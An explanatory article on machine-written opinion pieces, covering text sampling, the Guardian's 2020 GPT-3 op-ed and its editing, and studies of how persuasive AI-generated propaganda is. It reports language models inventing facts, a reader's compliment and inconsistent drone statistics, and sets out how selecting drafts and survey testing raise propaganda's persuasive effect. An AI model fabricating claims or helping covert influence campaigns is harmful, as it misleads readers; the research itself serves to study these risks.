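# Machine-written opinion articles: how much human editing they need, how persuasive they are, and what they mean for influence campaigns

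## Background: language models, opinion articles and influence campaigns

A machine-written opinion article is one whose text comes wholly or mostly from a language model. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Machine-written opinion articles drew wide attention in 2020, when The Guardian published one by GPT-3, a model from the American company OpenAI, and told readers that a machine had written it. By 2026, some contributors to the largest American newspapers were using language models to write their columns, and people running covert propaganda were also using them to write.

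### From prompt to draft

A language model starts from a prompt, the instructions and opening text that a person gives it. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability that this token comes next. In an example from RMIT, an Australian university, "time" is far more likely than "do" to follow "out of". To produce one draft, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and computes new probabilities for the longer text, repeating these steps until it reaches a length limit or picks a marker that ends the document.

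The probability of a whole draft is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token. Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so an early choice changes the probabilities of all the later ones.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, produced very poor text when they searched for the most probable continuation. Given a story about English-speaking unicorns, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Each time a phrase recurs, the model's probability for another repetition rises. Drawing tokens at random, in exact proportion to the model's probabilities, also failed. The vocabulary holds tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and although each is very improbable,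 together they come up often enough to make the text incoherent.

Practical systems therefore pick each token at random, but adjust the probabilities first. Suppose that after "out of" the model gives "time" 60%, "reach" 30% and "milk" 10%. A setting called temperature, t, raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0.5 the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, and close to zero the system picks "time" almost every time. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 90%, "milk" drops out, leaving "time" with a two-thirds chance and "reach" with one-third.

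This is why the same prompt gives many different drafts. Even if the top token had a 99% probability at every step, a draft of 1,000 tokens would consist entirely of top choices only about once in 23,000 attempts. The drafts differ in argument as well as wording, because one that opens with a joke about killer robots will tend to argue differently from one that opens with a statistic. Anyone who wants a good article can ask for ten drafts and publish the best, and readers have no way of knowing that the others existed.

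### Continuing text and following instructions

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. The prompt and draft together could be up to 2,048 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 English words. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, mostly in text from the internet, so it treated a request as text to continue. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was continuing a pattern that could plausibly appear on a web page.

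Users worked around this by careful prompting. To generate a news story, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 three earlier news articles, followed by the title and subtitle of the story they wanted. Without such examples, GPT-3 often treated the first sentence of a story as a tweet and produced replies to it. With them, American participants who read articles of about 200 words could tell whether a person or a machine had written them only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. However, GPT-3 had no access to the events behind a headline, so it could fill a story with plausible but false details. A false statement, quotation or figure that a model presents as fact is a fabricated claim, often called a hallucination.

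OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 to do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write sample answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the language model by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

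The contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so a skilled user could already have got part of the improvement by prompting. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the retraining as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. The retraining took less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. By this account, it mainly reduced the human work needed to get a usable draft of an article. But it probably also affects the content of the arguments. GPT-3's choice of argument reflected what tends to follow a similar opening on the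 web, while a model retrained in this way also leans towards what the people who ranked its outputs liked. GPT-3's arguments from 2020 may therefore be an unreliable guide to what a current model would say.

A model of late 2026 can write a complete, fluent op-ed from a one-sentence request. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as able to write persuasive posts in dozens of languages at marginal cost. Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, calls machine-written prose mediocre in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), but he also cites University of Michigan research in which readers with graduate training in creative writing came to prefer machine text after the researchers trained the models further on high-quality human writing.

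### Op-eds and their editors

An op-ed is a signed opinion article in a newspaper, usually by an outside contributor. The name comes from its place in print, opposite the editorial page. The New York Times replaced the term with "guest essay" in April 2021 (Nieman Lab, 2021), but "op-ed" is still common.

Who signs an opinion article matters a good deal. According to *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, the newspaper's guide for contributors, guest essays are typically 800 to 1,200 words long and make an argument in the author's own voice, based on expertise or experience. The author submits an annotated copy with a source for each factual claim. Staff check these, but the author is ultimately responsible for accuracy.

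In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Editing* (2005), David Shipley, who then ran the paper's op-ed page, described how its articles were edited. Editors correct grammar, apply the house style, trim the article to fit the available space and check facts. They may also add a transition, move a paragraph or cut a digression. They do not change the point of view, and the author must approve the edited text before it is published. Shipley gives the example of a writer who criticizes aggressive new police tactics in a town and claims the police had no reason to change their methods, although news reports show violence rising there. The editor contacts the writer, and together they look for wording that keeps the argument and is consistent with the facts.

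All this assumes that the author holds the view and can be reached by phone. A language model cannot approve a cut or take responsibility for a figure, so a person has to do both for a machine-written op-ed, and may also have to decide what position to argue.

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram, the detector that Albergotti used on newspaper opinion pages, labels an article as AI when it rates more than 80% of the text as machine-generated. A Pangram spokesperson puts its false-positive rate at 0.01%, or one human-written article in 10,000. If that is right, 300 human-written articles would probably produce no false positives, whereas a true rate of 1% would produce about three. The rate may also vary with the writer, since Stanford research suggests that detectors sometimes flag writing by people whose first language is not English.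 Even a perfect detector could not establish whether the argument was the named author's idea or the model's, because it analyzes only the finished text.

### Influence campaigns

An influence campaign is an organised effort to shift opinion that hides who is behind it or pretends to be many independent voices. The definition in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is also based on whether the actors conceal their true identity or intentions. Quelle and colleagues instead use the term "information operations" for coordinated activities of one state to influence opinion in another. Their definition covers state broadcasters that operate openly, but not a company or a party that deceives its own public. Deception about the speaker seems the better criterion for opinion articles, because readers judge an op-ed partly by who signed it.

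Falsehood would not work as the criterion, because influence operations also push predictions, which no one can yet call true or false. Quelle and colleagues point out that Russian operations push the claim that Ukraine cannot win the war.

Machine authorship would not work as a test for influence campaigns either, because some campaigns use human writers and some machine-written articles are not part of a campaign. In 2020 the influence campaign Peace Data ran a website that posed as an independent news outlet. Facebook traced its accounts there to people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company known for covert political messaging. The site's editors were invented and had computer-generated faces, but Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) found in *IRA Again* that real people wrote its articles, typically novice freelancers who apparently did not know who they were working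 for. Stubbs reported for Reuters that the site offered them up to $75 an article. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller, on the other hand, used AI to write a Wall Street Journal op-ed in August 2026 criticising the US Treasury secretary. Readers may object to how he wrote it, but it was not part of an influence campaign, and they knew whose opinion it was. Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI and stood by the piece, which Albergotti reports Pangram scored as 100% AI.

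Influence campaigns can target opinion pages directly. The Daily Beast's *Conservative Sites Pull Articles, Twitter Suspends Accounts After Daily Beast Investigation* describes a network of fake personas that got 46 publications to run more than 90 opinion pieces favourable to the United Arab Emirates.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

Whether an article changes minds is a question for a survey experiment. Researchers recruit, say, 1,000 people and let chance decide which half reads the article. The other half, the control group, reads nothing or something on an unrelated subject. Everybody then answers the same question, and the persuasive effect is a subtraction:

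persuasive effect = average opinion among readers − average opinion in the control group

Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and prior views, apart from chance differences. If their views afterward differ by more than chance can explain, the article must be the cause.

Suppose that 46% of the readers agree that AI is harmless, compared with 40% of the control group. The difference between the two percentages is the effect, 6 percentage points, which is an increase of 15 percent over the control group. The distinction between percentage points and percent matters most when the percentages are far apart. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write posts spreading claims from state propaganda. The share of responses that neither repeated the claim intact nor made it worse ranged from 9.3% to 91.0% across models, a gap of 81.7 percentage points, or nearly a tenfold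 difference. Many persuasion experiments instead ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, so the effect is measured in points on that scale.

With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the 6-point effect is about 6 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 0 to 12 points. With 5,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. Researchers therefore need thousands of participants to detect small effects.

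If machine-written and human-written articles get similar results in a survey experiment, they are about equally persuasive, and both may persuade readers a lot. The experiment shows the article to people who might never have opened it, so it measures the effect per reader and not how many readers the article would find.

### The two questions of 2020

The Guardian asked GPT-3 to convince readers that AI is harmless. This raised the questions of which arguments the model uses and how much human editing such a text needs, from the wording of the prompt to the last fact-check.

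The cost of a machine-written article depends largely on how much editing it needs. If an editor has to spend an afternoon on each one, a campaign like Peace Data gains little by replacing freelancers paid $75 an article. If the first draft can be published without editing, writing no longer limits how much the campaign can publish. The choice of arguments matters even when nobody is deceiving anyone, because a person can now ask for a persuasive case without having one in mind, and may put their name to reasons they didn't think of and haven't checked.

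## What counts as human editing: the GPT-3 op-ed of 2020

Human editing of a machine-written article is everything people do to the text, starting with the prompt. They choose the thesis and may supply arguments for it. They ask for several drafts, select the ones worth using, and may combine parts of them. They then cut, correct the wording and check facts, which is what newspapers ordinarily call editing. Finally, someone takes responsibility for the published text. A person can do one of these jobs thoroughly and skip another. Much of the disagreement about how heavily people edited The Guardian's GPT-3 op-ed arose because people counted different jobs as editing.

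### The commission and the prompt

Amana Fontanella-Khan, opinion editor of Guardian US, had the idea for the op-ed after reading a bedtime story written by an AI (Tobitt, 2020, *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*). She worked with Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, who had already published a blog written with GPT-3. The op-ed appeared on 8 September 2020 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Within three days readers had shared it more than 46,000 times.

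Hinton and Wagemans print the full prompt, which Guardian staff and Porr wrote, in *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?* It is about 110 words long and has two parts. In the first, the speaker introduces itself as an artificial intelligence, acknowledges that many people see it as a threat, cites Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, and promises that it will not. The second part asks for about 500 words, in simple and concise language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. It also supplies the argument that AI will make life easier and safer, and that self-driving cars, for instance, will make roads much safer because a computer is less prone to error than a person.

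Before GPT-3 generated any text, people had chosen the thesis, the speaker and the main opposing authority, and had written one complete argument. Because GPT-3 continues the text it is given, the first-person opening also set the voice for the rest of the article.

Some of the prompt's wording appeared in the published op-ed. The passage that Smith quoted in *California* magazine in 2021 contains four consecutive sentences from the human-written opening, from Hawking's warning to "Believe me." Hinton and Wagemans also found text by the people who set the task among the op-ed's 17 paragraphs. The road-safety argument seems to be missing. Hinton and Wagemans examined five distinct arguments that appeared relevant to the assigned thesis, and none is about driving. Either GPT-3 did not use the argument or the editors cut it.

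How much credit should the people who wrote the prompt get? Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, propose a way of measuring whose ideas a text contains, as distinct from who worded it. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model breaks the document into a list of separate facts.
2. The model rebuilds the document from that list, and the program computes how improbable the rebuilt text would be for a model that had seen only a generic description of the task.
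3. The program does the same for a document that the model wrote from the task description alone.
4. It deletes facts, one at a time, until the human document is no more surprising than the machine's. The score is the share of facts it had to delete.

With headlines as the task descriptions, 100 human-written news articles had a median score of 0.7, while articles the model wrote from the same headlines had a median of 0. The human articles scored about the same after a model translated them into German or Korean and back, even though the model had written every sentence of the translated versions.

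Under this approach, a detailed prompt counts as a human contribution only where the model would not have produced the same material without it. The Guardian's prompt would probably count for little, because Hawking's warning and safer roads are common topics in writing about AI, and a model asked only for a reassuring op-ed could well produce both. The decision to argue that AI is harmless was a human contribution, but the method doesn't count it because it treats that decision as part of the task. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) makes the related criticism that tools for tracing who wrote each part of a finished text overlook who set the goals.

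### Eight drafts and one composite

Porr generated eight drafts because the quality of GPT-3's output varied. Fontanella-Khan then combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. TechTalks' *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI* puts the eight drafts at 4,000 words and the published op-ed at a little over 1,100. By those figures, the editors discarded almost three-quarters of GPT-3's text. The 4,000-word total is an estimate that assumes each draft had the 500 words requested, but Hinton and Wagemans report that GPT-3 did not keep to the word limit.

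Hinton and Wagemans got their information about the drafts from a follow-up article that The Guardian published the next day. GPT-3 had also produced random lists from the internet, presumably from its training text, and the editors removed a lot of irrelevant writing. The follow-up reproduced one draft in full. Hinton and Wagemans judged that it could not have passed for a normal opinion piece that happened to be by an AI.

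Splicing can hide such failures more effectively than picking the best draft. Suppose that each paragraph GPT-3 writes has a 50% chance of being good enough to print, independently of the others, and that each draft has six paragraphs. The chance that a given draft is good throughout is then

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

and the chance that at least one of eight drafts is good throughout is

1 − (63/64)⁸ ≈ 12%

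Yet the eight drafts contain 48 paragraphs, of which about 24 will be good, more than enough for a 17-paragraph op-ed. The numbers are invented, but they show how an editor could assemble a readable article from eight drafts even if none was fit to publish on its own. The published op-ed is therefore fairly good evidence of what GPT-3's better paragraphs were like, but poor evidence of what an editor would have got from a single request.

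A composite article may not form a coherent argument. Hinton and Wagemans could treat each argument in the op-ed separately because none depended on a broader structure, and they noticed occasional contradictions. Two passages argued against the thesis. An editor who wanted the most persuasive article would probably have cut them, but Fontanella-Khan was selecting for variety. She told Tobitt that GPT-3's writing was cheeky in some places and earnest in others, and that she wanted readers to see what it could do.

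### Corrections, facts and responsibility

In a note under the op-ed, which TechTalks quotes, the editors said they had cut lines and paragraphs and changed their order in some places. They described this as no different from editing a human op-ed. Porr told *California* magazine's podcast that all the content came from GPT-3's output, "but not verbatim". He may have meant only the splicing, which he went on to describe, or also that the editors changed some of the wording. Outsiders would need the other seven drafts to find out.

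The editors left some plain errors in the op-ed. It says that "robot" is a Greek word meaning "slave", when it comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. It also quotes a compliment from an American reader of the author's earlier writing, though GPT-3 had no earlier columns and no readers. TechTalks points out that the op-ed expresses frustration at publications that supposedly killed GPT-3's previous op-eds. Both claims are fabricated, and an editor would at least remove an invented quotation from a human contributor's article.

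The editors may have deliberately left these passages in as examples of what GPT-3 writes. That would be reasonable in an article meant to demonstrate GPT-3, and few readers would have taken the fan letter seriously. But it would also make the op-ed a poor test of how long such editing takes, because an article that has to be true needs more checking.

GPT-3 could not be held accountable for the mistake about Greek either. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025) notes that only the human writers of such a text can be. In Scientific American, a researcher who submitted a paper to a journal with GPT-3 as first author described the practical difficulty. The submission form required the first author's last name, and the researcher entered "None". The form then had a question about whether all the authors consented to publication.

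*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountability should focus on the judgments that need a clear human owner, which is more useful than asking who wrote the sentences. Although GPT-3 got the byline, people made all of those judgments for the op-ed, including the choice of thesis, the choice of passages and the decision to print claims that nobody could support.

### The editors' two claims

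In the note, the editors said they could have run one of the drafts in full, and that the op-ed "took less time to edit than many human op-eds". Hinton and Wagemans call both claims very questionable.

Fontanella-Khan stood by the claim that a single draft could have run. She told Tobitt that publishing just one would have been "fine", but that readers would have missed everything in the others. The draft that The Guardian reproduced in full is evidence against her claim, although one of the other seven may have been better. Even if she was right, a typical draft may not have been publishable. If only one draft in four were, eight attempts would have a 90% chance of producing at least one.

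The claim about editing time is harder to assess because the editors gave no figures and some human op-eds take a very long time to edit. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), published the same day as the op-ed, suggested that the detailed introduction in the prompt could largely explain the speed. The editors also didn't need an author to approve their changes, which saves time regardless of the text's quality.

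Some people doubted the editors, but the writer of RMIT's account, who had used GPT-2 to write song lyrics, thought their description of the editing sounded about right. Smith reports Porr as saying that the editors had found the process easier than working with a human writer, or at least comparable, which is a slightly weaker claim than the one in the note.

Editing may also be quick partly because the text reads smoothly. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers revised abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Their changes to the AI-written abstracts were smaller by about 63 characters on average, and they edited less when they found an abstract more readable. An editor may therefore change little in a readable text even if its facts are wrong.

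The larger problem is what "editing" includes. If an editor read eight drafts totaling 4,000 words, took two or three paragraphs from each of seven, and corrected three words, the printed paragraphs would be almost identical to the originals. "Minimal editing" would accurately describe the corrections but not the selection, in which the editor rejected most of the text and decided what the article would argue.

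Common measures of editing also leave out the time an editor spent on discarded drafts, because they only compare a draft with its edited version. Levenshtein distance, for example, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study by Devatine and Abraham in which a measure based on text compression correlated with editing time at 0.81, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for Levenshtein distance. The compression measure seems clearly better, but it also leaves out the time spent on discarded drafts.

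TechTalks objected to the selection itself. Its writer had worked with many publications, and none had ever asked for eight versions of an article to choose the best parts. They rejected an article if they did not like it. Fontanella-Khan answered that the newspaper had followed its normal process, in which a writer sends a piece and the editors publish "the best, most interesting arguments". "It's what we do with human writers," she told Tobitt. She considered the result representative of the best GPT-3 could do.

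She has a point, because editors do choose among a contributor's arguments. But human contributors usually discard their own false starts before submitting, guided by what they want to say. With GPT-3, the editors did that work. They may well have spent less time on the sentences, but they took over a large part of the author's job. The op-ed may represent GPT-3's best passages, but none of the eight outputs was the published article.

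The fiercest critics exaggerated how much the editors had done. The Next Web quotes the science writer Martin Robbins, who compared the exercise to pasting together lines from spam e-mails and claiming that the spammers had composed *Hamlet*. The comparison seems unfair because the editors, by their own account, worked with whole lines and paragraphs and didn't build sentences out of scraps. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, called the op-ed "an absolute joke", but more usefully said it would have been interesting to see the eight essays themselves.

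### The headline

The claim that a robot wrote the "entire" article is much harder to defend than anything in the editors' note. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) distinguishes disclosure, saying whether AI was involved, from attribution, saying how and how much. The Guardian disclosed the use of AI as prominently as it could, but its attribution was wrong in the headline and only roughly right in the note at the bottom. Crediting the AI with the staff's work was an unusual mistake, since the 2025 paper reports that writers are far less likely to credit an AI than a human collaborator.

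Charlie Beckett, a media professor who leads a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, told Tobitt it was odd that the newspaper waited until the end to say that people had written the prompts and edited the text. He also disliked the "scary robots" cliché, because the subject was software, not an autonomous machine. He would have liked to see the raw output, and he saw "more human than robot errors". But he thought the op-ed was a reasonable piece of journalism and a great example of how text generation works best when journalists control it.

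Many of the more than 1,000 reader comments were about the headline. On 1 October Veena S (2020), in a fact-check for Logically Facts, found that GPT-3 had received a lot of human help. The programmer and poet Allison Parrish, whom Smith interviewed, said that crediting AI with the article was like crediting the pharaoh with the pyramids. In her comparison, the workers who built the pyramids included the people who built GPT-3 as well as those who stitched the drafts together. Her point about credit is fair, but the labour of building a model is spread over everything written with it, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of one more op-ed.

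A few days after the op-ed, The Guardian ran a response by Albert Fox Cahn headlined "A human wrote this article. You shouldn't be scared of GPT-3". Cahn argued that GPT-3 was useless without human inputs and edits. Strictly speaking that was true, because the model needed at least a prompt, but Porr had already shown that it could work with little other human help.

### Porr's earlier blog

In July 2020 Porr started a blog on the newsletter service Substack under the name Adolos. He wrote a title and an introduction for each post, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. He had no access to the model, so he sent his prompts to a PhD student who did. According to TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020), he chose the best of several outputs and pasted it in with very little editing. He fixed some grammar and caught GPT-3 attributing a Bob Dylan quotation to Emerson.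 The archive of *Nothing but Words* (Porr, 2020) lists five posts in the week from 26 July to 1 August, a pace that would be hard for one person writing unaided. He ended the experiment on 3 August with a post called "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics".

The blog's first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The post got nearly 200 upvotes and 71 comments, and the blog had about 26,000 visits. A few commenters guessed that GPT-3 was the author, and other users downvoted them.

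Porr made the model's task easier by choosing a subject that suited it. Business Insider (2020) reports that he picked productivity and self-help because GPT-3 is "not very good at being logical". A reflective post about overthinking can wander without bothering readers much, and it contains few facts to check. The Guardian's editors set a harder task by assigning a thesis that needed arguments. Choosing an easy subject is also a human contribution, because it may save hours of correction, even though it takes only seconds and can't be detected in the text.

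The post's popularity is weaker evidence of GPT-3's writing ability than it seems. TechTalks went through the 22 comment threads and found only one that approved of the article's points. Most commenters discussed their own and each other's experience of being unproductive, and some debated the title, which Porr had written. The 26,000 visits show only that people clicked on a title, and some may have left after a paragraph. Hacker News users had also picked this post out from the others on the blog. TechTalks judged it repetitive but consistent and on topic, roughly what a non-professional might write, and found the other posts visibly worse.

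TechTalks suspected that Porr had intervened more than he admitted. One post contains the sentence "Since I've started this blog I've overcome one plateau after another", and GPT-3 would have had no information about the blog or its earlier posts. But a model that imitates blog posts can produce that sentence without it. GPT-3 may have made up the op-ed's American reader in the same way.

TechTalks also suggested a proper test, in which Porr would publish his settings and the introduction he wrote for each post, and someone else would run the same prompts and compare the results. The Guardian's prompt is already public, so a similar check on the op-ed would mainly require the settings and the unpublished drafts. With the drafts, a reader could work out what the editors kept, what they changed, and whether any of the eight could have been published whole.

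## How much editing machine-written opinion text needs

The Guardian's editors gave no figures for how much they edited the GPT-3 op-ed, but two later experiments, one American and one British, provide figures on editing. One tested GPT-3 articles that nobody had reworded, and the other observed people editing AI-written paragraphs that were supposed to state their own political opinions.

How much editing a text needs depends on its purpose. An article can persuade readers even if its facts are wrong, and an accurate article can still misstate the views of the person who signs it.

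### Persuading readers

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared GPT-3 with working propagandists. They took six articles, 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. They summarized each article's thesis in one sentence, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians, or that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Several of these theses are false or debatable.

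GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each topic. Its prompt contained one or two sentences from the original article that stated its main point, and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as models of style and structure. The researchers discarded drafts that were much shorter or longer than the originals and did not edit the rest.

In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took the survey. Each person gave an opinion on four of the theses without reading about them, which provided the control group, and on the other two after reading an article about each.

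| What people read | Human work on the GPT-3 text | Agreed with the thesis | Persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | – | 24.4% | – |
| Original propaganda | – | 47.4% | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, all 18 drafts | Basic prompt | 43.5% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3, 16 drafts | Basic prompt; dropped two off-topic drafts | 45.6% | 21.2 |
| GPT-3, better prompt | Rewrote the prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 |
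| GPT-3, better prompt, best drafts | Rewrote the prompt; kept the most persuasive of three drafts per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 |

With only a basic prompt, GPT-3 wrote articles that had 83% of the persuasive effect of the propagandists' originals. Most of the shortfall came from two of the 18 GPT-3 articles, which a careful reading showed did not make the intended claim in either the title or the body. Without those two, the difference between GPT-3 and the propagandists was no longer statistically significant. The 18 articles total about 4,000 words, so checking them all would take perhaps half an hour.

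Improving the prompt worked about as well. The original propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, so the researchers corrected the three example articles and gave GPT-3 their own plain statement of the thesis. Agreement rose to 46.4%, which was again not significantly different from the figure for the original articles.

The originals were a fairly low standard to match. Only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy, and 52.4% thought they were well written. The topics may also have made persuasion easier. Goldstein points out in Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) that they were about foreign policy, on which people may know little and be undecided.

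Stafford doubts that the experiment measured persuasion at all in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a newsletter review that shares the paper's title. Participants read an article making a claim and then said whether they agreed with it. With nothing at stake, they might have said yes just because they had read it. This would inflate the measured effect of the original articles as well as GPT-3's, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them. But the comparison would be less impressive if participants mostly repeated what they had read, because an article would then only need to state its thesis clearly, which 16 of GPT-3's 18 drafts did.

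### Choosing the best draft

GPT-3 clearly beat the propagandists only in the last row of the table, and that result depends on how the researchers chose the drafts. For each topic, they used the draft that had produced the most agreement in the survey itself. Stafford objects that discarding the low scorers has to raise the average of the rest, so he thinks the comparison with the originals is meaningless.

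He is right that the method inflates the figure, but it is possible to estimate roughly by how much. Each draft's score includes some luck in who happened to read it. There were 42 articles in all, counting the six originals and 18 drafts from each version of the prompt. If the readers were spread evenly, about 390 people read each one, and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) was

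√(0.46 × 0.54 / 390) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

Choosing the best drafts raised agreement by 6.3 points, from 46.4% to 52.7%, but some of that gain could be luck. If three drafts are equally persuasive, the highest of their scores will on average be about 0.85 standard errors above their true level, or roughly 2 points here. Luck therefore probably explains no more than a third of the gain, and less if the drafts really differed, as they seem to have. Showing the winning drafts to new readers would give a better estimate.

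The comparison also favors GPT-3, because each topic had three GPT-3 articles but only one human-written original. If the propagandists had written three articles on each topic and the researchers had kept the best, the human score would have risen too.

An editor with three drafts doesn't know which will persuade most. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The researchers measured the messages' effects on more than 23,000 people, then asked 1,524 political professionals and over 21,000 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. Experience and expertise in the issue did not help the professionals.

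Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested whether messages chosen by people are more persuasive than unselected ones. In late 2022 they had people choose one of five messages written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in favour of a smoking ban or an assault weapons ban. The chosen messages raised other participants' support by 0.94 points more than unselected messages did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The margin of error runs from just below zero to 1.88, so selection may have had no effect. If the gain is real, it matters, because the unselected messages raised support by only about 2 to 4 points.

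A campaign could instead run a survey, as the researchers did. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 survey experiments by American campaigns, which tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. With this kind of testing, a propagandist might get close to the 52.7% figure. At the rate estimated above, it would take about 1,200 readers per topic.

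Stanford HAI's account omits the survey. It attributes the result of nearly 53% to editing the prompt and discarding articles that missed the point, which would suggest half an hour's work. By the paper's figures, either of those quick steps brought GPT-3 roughly level with the propagandists, but it clearly outperformed them only with the survey.

To persuade by this modest standard, GPT-3's text in 2021 needed a sensible prompt and someone to discard the failures, but no rewording. Models trained to follow instructions should stray from the intended argument less often, so even that check has probably become less important.

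### Getting the facts right

This work did not make the articles true. Stafford reprints one of GPT-3's drafts about drones, which begins with the claim that around 80% of US drone attacks have targeted civilians. The draft then gives a death rate of more than ten people a day, followed by averages of seven a month and four a week. These rates cannot all describe the same attacks. Yet Goldstein and colleagues do not identify this draft as significantly less persuasive than the originals.

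A propagandist might publish the draft anyway. An honest contributor would have to find a source for every figure and probably delete most of the article. The better prompt and the removal of off-topic drafts would not have helped, because this draft is on topic and states its thesis clearly.

Neither Goldstein and colleagues nor the British researchers measured how long fact-checking would take. A survey in *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) provides a little evidence. Writers working in languages including German, French and Swahili used chatbots to draft marketing texts, exchanging between one and 18 messages with them. Most of the 36 responses suggested that the final draft needed only polishing. In two cases, in Egyptian Arabic and Swahili, writers reported that the chatbots gave false information about cultural festivities, which they could catch because they already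 knew something about them.

A machine-written op-ed may also contain more claims that need checking than one its author wrote alone. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model however they liked. Essays by participants who relied heavily on the model contained more statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience. An author can usually vouch for her own anecdotes from memory, but she has to look up a statistic that a model supplied. Newspapers have already printed fabricated claims that nobody checked.

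### Saying what the author thinks

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people edit AI text meant to express their own views. In mid-2025, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions, drawn from a list of 100 on subjects such as immigration and climate policy. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on either the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph. Participants edited the AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion.

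Writers changed the machine-written paragraph only 23% of the time, which suggests that most saw little to fix. Their edits were mostly slight, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the paragraph before and after. This measure is based on Levenshtein distance and is 1 when the two texts are identical. In a paragraph of 800 characters, a score of 0.96 would mean replacing about 32 characters, or five or six words. But a high similarity doesn't prove that an edit was trivial, because a tiny change can reverse the meaning. Changing "Fuel taxes should now rise" to "Fuel taxes should not rise" replaces one character out of 26, which also gives a similarity of 0.96.

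The writers also preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and their own in 16%. They had already written their own paragraphs, so they weren't choosing the AI version to save effort. Just over half of those who preferred the AI paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

The AI paragraphs changed how the writers came across to other people. A further 10,017 British adults rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had played any part. Röttger and colleagues compared ratings of the same writers based on their own paragraphs and on the AI paragraphs, including the writers' edits. They left out cases where writers had preferred their own version. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI text made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident. The odds that a reader placed the writer above any given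 level of education were 5.3 times higher with the AI text. If half of readers put a writer above a certain level based on her own paragraph, about 84% would do so based on the AI version.

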